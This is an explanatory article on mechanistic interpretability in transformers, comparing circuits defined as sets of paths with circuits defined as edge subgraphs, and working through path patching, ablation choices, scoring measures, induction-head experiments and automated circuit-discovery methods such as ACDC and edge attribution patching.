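# Circuits as sets of paths and circuits as subgraphs of edges

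## What is a circuit in a transformer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In this field, a circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers describe a circuit either by listing the connections between components that the behaviour needs, or by listing whole paths, each of which runs from the network's input through a chain of components to its output.

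A list of paths can hold more information than a list of edges, even when the paths share only one component. Suppose M receives signals from A and B and sends its output to C and D, and the behaviour needs A's signal to reach C and B's signal to reach D. The edges are A–M, B–M, M–C and M–D. These edges would be the same if the behaviour needed A's signal to reach D and B's to reach C, so they don't show which signal must reach which recipient. A list of paths distinguishes the two cases, because it contains A–M–C and B–M–D in the first and A–M–D and B–M–C in the second.

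### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

Most research on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits are converted into probabilities for the next token. Between input and output, each position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every component adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this sum as a communication channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself.

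Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It uses the residual stream to compute a query at the position receiving the information, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. How well the query matches a key determines how much of the corresponding value the head moves. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the residual stream at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many circuit studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

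Because every component only adds, the residual stream after any layer equals the embedding plus the outputs of all components so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ.

A head in layer 9 reads a sum that includes the output of layer 1 as a separate term, so researchers can treat that term as a direct connection from layer 1 to layer 9. Layer normalisation complicates this because it rescales the residual stream before a component reads it, and the scale depends on the whole sum. Elhage et al. and Barez et al. both fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights and leave the remaining factor out of their equations.

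*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two of its heads, called induction heads, act at the second "John". They attend to the token after the first "John", which they can locate because earlier heads have written the preceding name there. Later heads use the induction heads' output in two ways, as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that this name has occurred before. An induction head therefore draws on several sources and serves two uses, much like M above. Here, though, both uses run through the same later heads, so even a list of paths between whole heads would not separate them, and doing so would require smaller components.

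### One network, two drawings

To define a circuit exactly, researchers first represent the model as a computational graph, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes compute values and whose edges carry them. The same model can be represented by different graphs, because researchers can choose both the nodes and the edges. The nodes can be heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or a separate copy of each head for each token position, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

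A network with two functions is enough to show this. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

Here the residual stream has two layers. Layer f₀ reads the input and adds its output to the input, and layer f₁ reads that sum and adds its own output.

In the first drawing, the sum f₀(x) + x is a node, S. The six edges run from the input x to f₀ and S, from f₀ to S, from S to f₁ and the output Y, and from f₁ to Y. The second drawing, the direct-edge graph, has no node for the sum. Each component, like the output, has a separate edge from the input and from every earlier component whose output it can receive. This graph also has six edges: x to f₀, x to f₁, x to Y, f₀ to f₁, f₀ to Y, and f₁ to Y.

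A path is a chain of edges from input to output, and both drawings have four paths. Each path corresponds to one occurrence of x in the formula. With the occurrences numbered, the formula is f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

| With the sum as a node | Direct-edge graph | Occurrence of x |
|---|---|---|
| x → S → Y | x → Y | x₀ |
| x → f₀ → S → Y | x → f₀ → Y | x₁ |
| x → S → f₁ → Y | x → f₁ → Y | x₂ |
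| x → f₀ → S → f₁ → Y | x → f₀ → f₁ → Y | x₃ |

Like M, the node S receives two signals and passes its result to two recipients. If a behaviour needs only the second and third paths of the table, those paths use all six edges in the first drawing, so listing their edges excludes nothing. In the direct-edge graph they use only four edges, which leaves out f₀ → f₁ and x → Y. Redrawing helps because S only adds its inputs, and a sum can be split into its terms without loss. A head or an MLP layer cannot be split this way, so redrawing removes the ambiguity at sums but not at these components.

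The direct-edge graph of a real model is large. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a number that follows from the architecture. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), each with an edge from the embedding and from all thirteen components of every earlier layer, for a total of 31,320 edges. The MLP layers, which also read the heads of their own layer, add 1,014 edges, and the final logits add 157. This count ignores token positions, so one edge represents the same connection at every position in the text.

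### Replacing values inside the network

The graph shows what could influence what. To learn which influences matter for a behaviour, researchers intervene by patching. They choose a reference input, on which the model shows the behaviour they want to explain, and a counterfactual input, which is usually similar but lacks whatever drives the behaviour. For their counterfactual inputs, Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and no answer stood out. The researchers run the model on the counterfactual input and store its internal values, then run it on the reference input and overwrite a chosen value with the stored one. If the output barely changes, the overwritten value carried little that matters to the difference between the two inputs.

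If r is the reference input and c is the counterfactual input, patching the whole node f₁ in the small network gives f₁(f₀(c) + c) + f₀(r) + r. Patching only the edge from f₀ to f₁ gives f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r. In this second case, f₁ receives f₀(c) while the output receives f₀(r) in the same run. If the sum is drawn as a single node, the graph has no edge from f₀ to f₁ to patch.

Some researchers instead overwrite the value with zero or with the component's average over many inputs, which are both forms of ablation. This choice can change the result a lot. For example, if f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with r = 1 and c = 2, the unaltered output is 12. The output becomes 28 if the edge from f₀ to f₁ carries the counterfactual value, 4 if it carries zero, and 19 if it carries the average of f₀ over the two inputs.

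Wang and colleagues objected to using zero because it is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a kind of constant. Zeros also gave noisy results in their experiments. They instead used averages, which remove what varies across a set of inputs and preserve what stays the same. An average over their original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is duplicated, which is the information the task depends on, so they averaged over the three-name sentences.

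Conmy and colleagues prefer counterfactual values because they argue that zeros and averages take a model too far from any state it could really be in. Counterfactual values only partly avoid this problem. The component really does produce the transplanted value, but the recipient may still get an unfamiliar mixture. In the numerical example, f₁ receives 5, whereas the two inputs by themselves give it 3 and 6. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, Conmy and colleagues' automated search also did poorly with counterfactual values, but recovered the known circuits perfectly with zeros.

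The choice of counterfactual input also determines what a test can detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number, and the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of one attention head reduced that share to 82.5%, and doing the same to another head reduced it to 83.9%. When they patched in a different number instead, the shares were 88.0% and 88.3%. This fits their guess that the two heads help the model recognise that the token is a number. If the counterfactual is also a number, the test leaves such heads out of the circuit, and whether they should be included depends on the behaviour under study.

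### What someone who proposes a circuit claims

The basic claim about a proposed circuit is that it is sufficient for a behaviour. If the circuit keeps running on the reference input while the rest of the network is replaced, the behaviour should remain. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph "sufficient to reproduce a specified behavior". Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, requires the circuit's performance to stay within a fixed margin of the full model's.

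A claim about a circuit must specify the graph, the inputs and a measure of how far the output may move. The circuit can be a set of the paths that matter. To test it, researchers feed the counterfactual input to all the other paths, which requires a separate copy of the input for every path (the treeified graph). The circuit can also be a subgraph of the edges that matter, with every other edge carrying a replacement value. A third, coarser option is to keep or replace whole nodes, as Wang and colleagues did in their final check. The difference between the logits of the two names averaged 3.56 in the full model. With only their circuit intact, the average was within 0.46 of that, so the circuit kept 87% of the original performance.

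That figure holds for sentences built from the paper's templates, and a circuit that suffices for those may not suffice for a wider set of inputs. When the prompt included an extra sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the full model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Some heads in the circuit also showed an attention pattern that the original analysis had not covered.

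A circuit can also be sufficient without including everything the model can use. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority reproduces the result, so a circuit that leaves out the other voters passes the test perfectly. GPT-2 small behaves a little like this. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the answer to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. They also tried a smaller circuit that omitted these backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the complete circuit did, but further knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

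### From path expansion to subgraphs

The path view of circuits came first. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues took transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers and multiplied out the product of their layers into a sum with one term for each end-to-end path, which they called path expansion. According to *Circuit Discovery*, course notes by Yao and Prakash (2024), most work on model internals until 2022 looked at particular features or neurons. Wang and colleagues then traced a whole circuit backwards from the logits with tests between a sender and a receiver. They gave one head its counterfactual value, held all other heads at their reference values, recorded what a later component would have received, and ran the model again with only that component's input altered. Each test covers a stretch in the middle of the network, and in 2023 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method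 to any set of end-to-end paths.

In the same year, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges. For the task of continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, their algorithm kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls their version of the graph the standard one in later circuit discovery, and most recent papers define a circuit as a subgraph. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses this definition, as does *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which also requires the subgraph to be causally responsible for the task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also treats circuits as subgraphs and notes that researchers often fix the rest of the network to constants such as zeros or averages. Recent papers still use paths, but usually in a secondary role. *Revealing Pathway Interactions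 in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) scores individual paths through feedforward networks. To score a circuit, it first specifies the permitted neurons and edges, then adds up the contributions of every path that stays within them.

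## How is a set of paths tested as a circuit?

To test a set of paths, a researcher sends the reference input along those paths and the counterfactual input along all the others. An ordinary run can't do this because paths share components, and each component sends the same output to every later component that reads it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solved this in 2023 by copying the shared parts of the graph. They called the method path patching, a name Wang and colleagues had already given to a narrower test.

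### What a hypothesis contains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write a hypothesis as H = (𝒢, δ, P, D), where

- 𝒢 is a computational graph of the model;
- δ is a dissimilarity measure, which gives a number for how far apart two outputs are;
- P is the path set, the paths that supposedly carry the input's effect on the output;
- D is a distribution over pairs (r, c) of a reference input and a counterfactual input.

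The choice of graph determines which paths exist. A researcher can split the model into heads or token positions. They can also rewrite a single value as a sum, such as its projection onto a subspace plus the remainder, and test whether only one of the two parts matters.

If the output is a single number, δ can be the absolute difference. If the output is a probability distribution, a common choice is the KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Researchers can also use the model's loss as the output of the graph. The loss is the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, and the correct token is always taken from the reference text. Paths that only move probability from one wrong token to another then count as unimportant, which should leave fewer paths to explain.

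The claim includes the dataset D because a network may use different parts for different texts. The counterfactual can be an altered version of the reference text or another text drawn at random from the same dataset.

### Giving every path its own input

The two-function network from the previous section, G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, is small enough to copy by hand. In the drawing with the sum as a node, S feeds both f₁ and the output Y. The first step gives f₁ and Y separate copies of S, each with its own copy of f₀ upstream. The input x now feeds four places, two in each copy, and the second step gives each place its own x. In the resulting treeified graph every node has a single recipient, and each copy of the input belongs to exactly one path. This is the numbered formula from before, now with four separate inputs:

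G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are equal, G_T gives the same output as G, so the copying can change the output only if the tester sets some of the inputs to different values.

Take the hypothesis that only the path through f₀ and then f₁ is unimportant. This could be true of a transformer if f₁ were an attention layer that read one part of the residual stream while f₀ wrote to another. The path set P contains the other three paths, so x₀, x₁ and x₂ take the reference value r and x₃ takes the counterfactual value c:

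G_H(r, c) = f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r

Patching the edge from f₀ to f₁ in the direct-edge graph gave the same expression because only one path uses that edge. The procedure is a deterministic version of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

If the hypothesis were instead that only the direct path from x to f₁ matters, the test would compute f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(c) + c. Software needs to compute f₀(c) only once, even though it appears twice. Reusing results this way matters in real models, where the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

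That saving depends on all unimportant paths receiving the same c. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give several reasons for not drawing a separate counterfactual for each path. Suppose three components all compute the same function f and a later one averages their outputs. With one shared counterfactual, the average is f(c), a value the model could produce, but with three different ones the average may be unlike anything the later component normally receives.

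Another reason is that paths can cancel. Let f₀(x) = −x, so that f₀(x) + x is always zero. If only one of the two paths receives c, the sum becomes r − c or c − r, and each path looks important. If both receive the same c, the sum stays at zero, and the pair correctly counts as unimportant. If they received different counterfactuals, they would no longer cancel. In a real network, the paths may cancel only on the texts in D, and the pair could then matter on other texts.

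Path patching also takes less compute than causal scrubbing, an earlier and more general method, because each test uses only two inputs. In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis also includes what information each component carries, and the tester swaps in values from other inputs for which that information is the same.

### Scoring the result

Strictly, a hypothesis holds only if G_H(r, c) equals G(r) for every pair in D. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too demanding for modern networks, because it forces the researcher to keep nearly every component or restrict D severely. They measure the average unexplained effect instead:

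AUE(H) = E[δ(G(r), G_H(r, c))]

E stands for the average over pairs drawn from D. For comparison they compute the average total effect, which is the change when every path receives the counterfactual:

ATE(H) = E[δ(G(r), G(c))]

The proportion explained puts the two on one scale:

proportion explained = (1 − AUE(H) / ATE(H)) × 100%

For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z² again, so G(1) = 12 and G(2) = 42. Let D contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) with equal probability, and let δ be the absolute difference.

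| | G(r) | Output if only the f₀–f₁ path is unimportant | Output if only the f₀–f₁ path is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, c = 2 | 12 | 28 | 22 |
| r = 2, c = 1 | 42 | 22 | 28 |
| AUE | | (16 + 20) / 2 = 18 | (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 |
| Proportion explained | | 40% | 60% |

The average total effect is 30 in both columns. One path alone scores better than the other three together, because squaring makes the output especially sensitive to what f₀ passes to f₁.

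The two percentages add up to 100 here, but they don't have to, and a score can even be negative. If one path contributes 3x to the output and another contributes −2x, changing x from 1 to 2 changes the output by only 1. Keeping only the −2x path means leaving its input at 1 while changing the other path's input to 2. The output is then 3·2 − 2·1 = 4 instead of the model's 1, so the unexplained effect is 3 and the score is −200%. Keeping only the 3x path gives a score of −100%.

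The denominator can also give a poor hypothesis a high score. Suppose a network that chooses between two answers has a loss close to zero, and that its loss rises to 10 when it receives the wrong input. A path set that leaves the network guessing at random has a loss of about 0.69 and scores 93%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss of a uniform guess in such cases, which lowers this score to zero. They also suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead of the average when rare failures matter, since the average can stay low even if the effect is large for a few inputs.

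### Errors that cancel in the average

The order of averaging matters too. AUE takes the size of the change on each example and then averages. Some studies average first and compare the results, so that the measure becomes

|E[L(G_H(r, c), y)] − E[L(G(r), y)]|

where L is the loss and y is the correct answer for r. There can be a good reason for this. Consider prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, mixed with an equal number that ask which is smaller. A component that merely favours the more common animal name helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Averaging first removes its contribution, which suits a researcher who wants to find the components that store facts about animals.

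Averaging first can also let a false hypothesis pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two-bit inputs. The correct answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, but the model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters to the model. Replacing the first bit at random corrects as many answers as it spoils, so the average error stays at 0.5 and the hypothesis appears to explain everything. Under AUE, the proportion explained is 0%, because the error changes by 1 in half the cases, exactly as often as when both bits are replaced.

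The model in that example does no better than chance, but the problem can also affect better models. In another of Scheurer and colleagues' examples, a model adds up a list of numbers and always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. If someone assumes this number is irrelevant and replaces it at random, the error falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, which is better than the 6 that random answers would give. Scheurer and colleagues advise looking at individual examples and taking extra care when a model does badly on the task, because replacements can then reduce its errors by accident. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the 87% reported for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small also comes from comparing two averages, so this kind of cancellation could affect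 it.

### Sufficient does not mean complete

A path set can have a perfect AUE of zero and still omit paths the model uses. In the majority vote described earlier, if there are five voters, each of the ten groups of three has an AUE of zero. The full set of five also has an AUE of zero, and a researcher who prefers shorter explanations would pick a group of three, even though the model counts all five votes.

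Real networks may come close to this when they add up several correlated heuristics inside a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. Once a few heuristics have pushed the sum far enough, the rest barely change the output, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend treating AUE only as evidence of sufficiency.

Wang and colleagues had proposed a separate check for completeness. Let F(M) be the model's average performance and F(C) the circuit's, and let K be any group of components inside the circuit. Removing K from both should leave them performing about equally well, so the incompleteness score

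|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small for every K. This check catches the group of three voters. If K contains two of them, the circuit is left with one working voter and fails, while the full model still has three and gets the right answer.

Checking every group K is impossible for a circuit of realistic size, because the number of groups grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random groups, whole classes of heads, and groups built up one component at a time to maximize the score. Their circuit did well on the first two kinds, but some groups of the third kind had scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit was missing something substantial. These groups mostly mixed heads of different kinds, and the researchers could not say what the groups had in common.

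Path patching also can't prove a hypothesis, since that would mean testing every possible input. Even within D, a limited sample can miss rare inputs on which the hypothesis fails. The method locates a behaviour but doesn't describe the computation, so two researchers could agree on a path set and still disagree about what its components do.

### Three tests that share a name

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards, from a receiver to the heads that send it information, using a test they called path patching. They froze all heads except the sender at their reference outputs, but let the model recompute its MLP layers and layer normalisations.

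Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through a head between sender and receiver. Routes through MLP layers stay open. *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that introduces a software library for patching, separates this procedure from edge patching, which changes a single direct connection. The difference shows up in a small chain with a head a, an MLP layer m and a later head b. If we leave out layer normalisation, b normally receives r + a(r) + m(r + a(r)). The two tests change this to:

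- sender-to-receiver: r + a(c) + m(r + a(c))
- edge patching: r + a(c) + m(r + a(r))

In the sender-to-receiver test, a's counterfactual output also reaches b through m. Edge patching does not change m's output. A path-set test can reproduce either result, because a researcher may declare all the paths that use either connection unimportant. It can also change only the route through m, which gives r + a(r) + m(r + a(c)).

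The tests also usually differ in what counts as success. Wang and colleagues replaced the connection they suspected and looked for a large change. In their name-completion task, replacing the direct influence of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 on the logits sharply lowered the model's preference for the right name (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). Replacing the direct influence of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Tracing back one step, they found that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 affect the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead replace everything they consider unimportant at once and hope to see almost no change.

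Testing connections one at a time can give a different result from testing them together. In the vote among five, replacing one voter never changes the result, so a search that tests one connection at a time finds none of them important, even though replacing all five at once does change the result. One-at-a-time tests are useful for tracing information backwards through a model, but they don't show that all the connections they found unimportant can be replaced together.

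Later papers use the name "path patching" in all these ways. Barez and colleagues use it to mean replacing the value on a single edge, while *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as an intervention on one specific path. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) specifies the whole chain of components through which the new input reaches the logits. In one experiment it patches two chains at once, both starting with attention layer 10 and MLP layer 10. One then goes straight to the logits, and the other passes through MLP layer 11 first. *Observable Propagation* (2023) uses its own variant, which starts from paths with a single edge and which it says differs slightly from the published version. *APP* (2025) calls path patching one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, but describes it as a way to find influential components. To interpret a reported "path patching"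 result, a reader therefore needs to know which values the researchers replaced and which the model recomputed.

### How much of induction do the expected paths explain?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried their path-set test on induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence as it continued before. Their model was small even by 2023 standards, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. It received positional information only in its queries and keys, so this information never entered the residual stream.

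Judging by their attention patterns, head 0.0 is a previous-token head, which mostly attends to the token just before the current one, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. The data were 100,000 text excerpts that the model had not seen in training, cut to their first 300 tokens. The counterfactuals were other excerpts chosen at random. The graph included the loss at each token, so the hypotheses had to account only for the probability of the token that actually came next.

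Paths that avoid heads 1.5 and 1.6 always kept the reference input, so the experiment measured only what these two heads contribute. When every path through these heads received the counterfactual input, the average absolute change in loss was 0.702 per token. This change corresponds to a score of 0%, and a score of 100% would mean that the loss stayed the same on every example.

A line from a pop song illustrates the mechanism they began with. After the first "I missed you so" the model predicts "much", but the song continues with "bad". When the phrase returns, the model correctly predicts "bad". On the standard account, head 0.0 acts at "bad" and records that "so" came before it. At the second "so", the induction head searches for a token preceded by "so", finds "bad" and copies it. The induction heads should therefore need only the following:

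- for the value, the token "bad", taken directly from its embedding;
- for the query, the second "so", also taken directly;
- for the key, whatever head 0.0 writes at "bad".

In the song example this gives 15 paths: one for the value, one for the query, and 13 for the key. The key has 13 because the researchers at first let head 0.0 draw on any token up to "bad". They tested each restriction alone, leaving the heads' other two inputs intact, and then imposed all three together. The table shows the proportion explained as they revised the hypothesis.

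| Hypothesis | Value only | Query only | Key only | Query and key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Long | – | – | – | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Final | – | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The standard account thus explained little more than a quarter of what the two heads contribute. The researchers based their first revision on the attention patterns. Several layer-0 heads attend partly to the token at their own position, so part of their output is just a transformed copy of that token. The induction heads could easily have learned to read this copy as well as the original. So the researchers added eight paths to the query, one from the current token through each layer-0 head, and eight similar paths to the value. To test the query, they computed it on a hybrid text, with the last token from the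 reference and everything before it from the counterfactual.

They treated the key differently, dropping all tokens earlier than the one just before "bad" to make the hypothesis smaller, and adding paths from that preceding token through every layer-0 head. The score for the key rose by only about two points, while those for the value and the query rose by more than twenty. This suggested that the dropped tokens had carried useful information.

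The second revision put some of them back. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but others, especially 0.6, spread their attention over several recent ones. The model might therefore match on more than one token, so that "you so" followed by "bad" counts for more than "so" alone. The researchers extended the key to the three tokens before "bad" and the query to the last three tokens of the text, the shortest window that worked well. This raised the overall score from 48.6% to 55.2%. The key now draws on several earlier tokens while the value draws only on "bad" itself, although both read from the same layer-0 heads. This difference would be hard to express as a list of edges between these heads.

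For the last revision, they looked at where the hypothesis failed. They took a single text, sampled many counterfactuals for it, and averaged the change in loss at each token, keeping the sign to see the direction of the error. In a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste, patching head 1.5 raised the loss where "Bat" and "Newport" were repeated, but lowered it at "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival". The article had just mentioned the Newport Folk Festival, so the original model's induction favoured "Folk", and damaging the induction improved the prediction.

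From this they guessed that head 1.5 also does what they called parroting, which is predicting that any word that appeared earlier may appear again, whatever came before it. To check this, they scored the second revision separately on tokens where induction tends to help and on repeats of less common tokens. The unexplained effect was 0.219 out of 0.907 on the induction tokens (76% explained) and 0.777 out of 1.444 on the repeats (46% explained). The lower percentage on the repeats fits their guess. However, the full-dataset figures listed with these scores, 0.244 out of 0.432, give 44% explained, not the 55.2% reported earlier. They do not explain why the baseline here is 0.432 rather than 0.702, so the subset scores are safer to compare with each other than with the main results.

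To parrot a word, head 1.5 needs information about the word itself, but its key had so far carried only information about what came before the word. The final revision let the token at "bad" reach the key of head 1.5, both directly and through the layer-0 heads, and the score rose to 73.5%. Keeping every path would give 100% by definition, so a higher score by itself shows little. The gains count as evidence because each revision added a modest number of paths for a specific reason.

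An earlier study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, followed similar steps on a model of the same design and got higher scores. Its version of the standard account recovered 35% of the loss, and its later hypotheses recovered 86% to 91%. But it compared average losses, which allows errors to cancel. It also used only tokens where induction tends to help, and the scores were lower when measured on all tokens.

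That study also found that two layer-0 heads, 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Their output is nearly the same as if they had attended to the current token itself, but a test that restricts paths by token position can miss this, because replacing those earlier positions changes the output. This could account for part of the 26.5% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left unexplained, since their query and value paths allow only a few nearby positions.

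## How is a subgraph of edges tested, and which paths does it keep?

A researcher tests a subgraph of edges by running the model on the reference input r and patching every edge outside the subgraph at once. Each patched edge carries its sender's stored output from an ordinary run on the counterfactual input c. The edges in the subgraph carry what their senders compute during the patched run. As with a path set, the result should stay close to that of an ordinary run on r.

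Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a component v as

Σ over edges u → v of [i · z_u + (1 − i) · z′_u]

where i is 1 if the edge is kept and 0 if it is cut. Here z′_u is the stored output of the sender u, and z_u is its output in the patched run. The value z_u can differ from what u outputs in an ordinary run on r, because some of the edges into u may themselves be cut.

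Two recipients may need different sums of earlier outputs, so they can no longer read from one shared residual stream. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore store all earlier outputs and add them up separately for each recipient, which uses more memory.

### The paths that a subgraph keeps

Testing an edge subgraph gives the same result as testing the set of all paths whose edges are all kept. The path test runs on the treeified graph, where each path has its own copy of the input. We can see why the results match by comparing the two tests, starting at the output Y.

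Take any component u that Y reads from. There are two cases:

- If u → Y is cut, every path ending in that edge contains a cut edge, so none of them is in the path set. This copy of u therefore has c at all of its inputs and outputs z′_u, which is also what a cut edge carries in the subgraph test.
- If u → Y is kept, the paths ending in that edge may or may not be in the set, depending on their earlier edges. We then apply the same two cases to each edge entering u, and continue backwards.

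The graph has no cycles, so this ends at the input. If a copy of the input connects to Y through kept edges alone, it belongs to a path in the set and receives r. Every other copy has a cut edge between it and Y and receives c. Every function therefore gets the same values in both tests, so the two tests produce the same output.

The argument also shows why two values per component are enough. In the treeified graph, all copies of u with a cut edge on their path to Y output z′_u. The remaining copies all have the same kept and cut edges before them, so they output z_u. An arbitrary path set can require more values. To keep only A–M–C and B–M–D, for example, we must send C and D different versions of M's output.

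All of this holds even if the components are nonlinear. It also holds with layer normalisation, as long as we treat the normalisation as part of the component that reads the sum.

The two-function network provides a convenient check, again with f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(z) = z², r = 1 and c = 2. Its unaltered output is 12.

| Edges cut | Patched run | Paths kept | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ → f₁ | f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r | all but x → f₀ → f₁ → Y | 28 |
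| x → f₀ | f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(c) + r | x → Y and x → f₁ → Y | 30 |
| f₁ → Y | f₁(f₀(c) + c) + f₀(r) + r | x → Y and x → f₀ → Y | 39 |
| x → f₁, x → Y and f₀ → Y | f₁(f₀(r) + c) + f₀(c) + c | x → f₀ → f₁ → Y | 22 |

The expressions in the first and last rows match those from path patching for the same path sets. In the second row, cutting one edge removes two paths because both begin with that edge.

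It also follows that a kept edge has no effect unless it lies on a complete path of kept edges. Hanna and colleagues delete edges that don't before they report a circuit's size. They used a fast scoring method, described below, to choose 100 and then 200 edges of GPT-2 small for subject-verb agreement. The deletion removed every edge from both circuits because the chosen edges did not form a single complete path. Both circuits therefore just reproduced the model's output on the counterfactual input.

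### Replacement values must come from one run

The equivalence depends on every cut edge carrying a value from the same run on c. It fails, in general, if researchers instead replace each component's output with its own average.

Suppose the averages in the two-function network are taken over the inputs 1 and 2. Then x averages 1.5, the output of f₀ averages 3, and the output of f₁ averages 22.5. No single input gives all three values, since f₁ outputs 20.25 when x is 1.5.

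As a result, two subgraphs that keep the same paths can behave differently. If we cut f₁ → Y, the output is 22.5 + 2 + 1 = 25.5. If we keep that edge but cut both edges into f₁, then f₁ receives 1.5 + 3 and outputs 20.25, for a total of 23.25. Both subgraphs keep only the paths x → Y and x → f₀ → Y. With replacement values from the run on c, both would output 39.

Zeros cause no problem in this network because both functions return zero when they receive zero. But if a component has a constant term, zeros cause the same problem as averages, because the component outputs a nonzero value even when all its inputs are zero.

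Averages and zeros can still be reasonable replacement values, and Hanna and colleagues expect averages to give results similar to theirs. But with these values, the subgraph's score no longer equals the score of a path set under path patching. To keep the two scores equal, researchers can instead follow Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who allow the input c itself to be an average of inputs or a vector of zeros. All replacement values then still come from a single run.

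### How researchers choose the edges

A model with n edges has 2ⁿ possible subgraphs, so researchers can't test them all. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it cuts the incoming edges one at a time. If a cut increases the distance between the subgraph's output and the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays cut. Otherwise ACDC restores it.

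ACDC leaves earlier cuts in place, so it can detect some of what separate tests miss. In the majority vote among five, it cuts the first two voters it tries, finds that cutting a third would change the result, and keeps the remaining three. The order in which it tries the voters determines which three it keeps.

ACDC runs the model at least once for every edge. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, this makes it impractical for models with billions of parameters. CodeLlama-13B, one of the models they studied, has 3.88 million edges.

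Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of cutting every edge from just two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a method for finding circuits. The score of an edge is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z′_u and z_u are the sender's outputs in ordinary runs on c and r, respectively. L is the measure of performance, and ∇_v L is its gradient with respect to the input of v on the reference run. The score is the change in the edge's value multiplied by how sensitive L is to the receiver's input. A single backward pass is enough because v receives the sum of its incoming edges. A small change to any edge changes the sum by the same amount, so all edges into v share one gradient.

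In the two-function network, let L be the output. The value on the edge f₀ → f₁ changes from 2 to 4, and the gradient at the input of f₁ is 2 × 3 = 6, so the score is 2 × 6 = 12. Cutting the edge raises the output by 16. The score is too low because the square gets steeper as its input grows.

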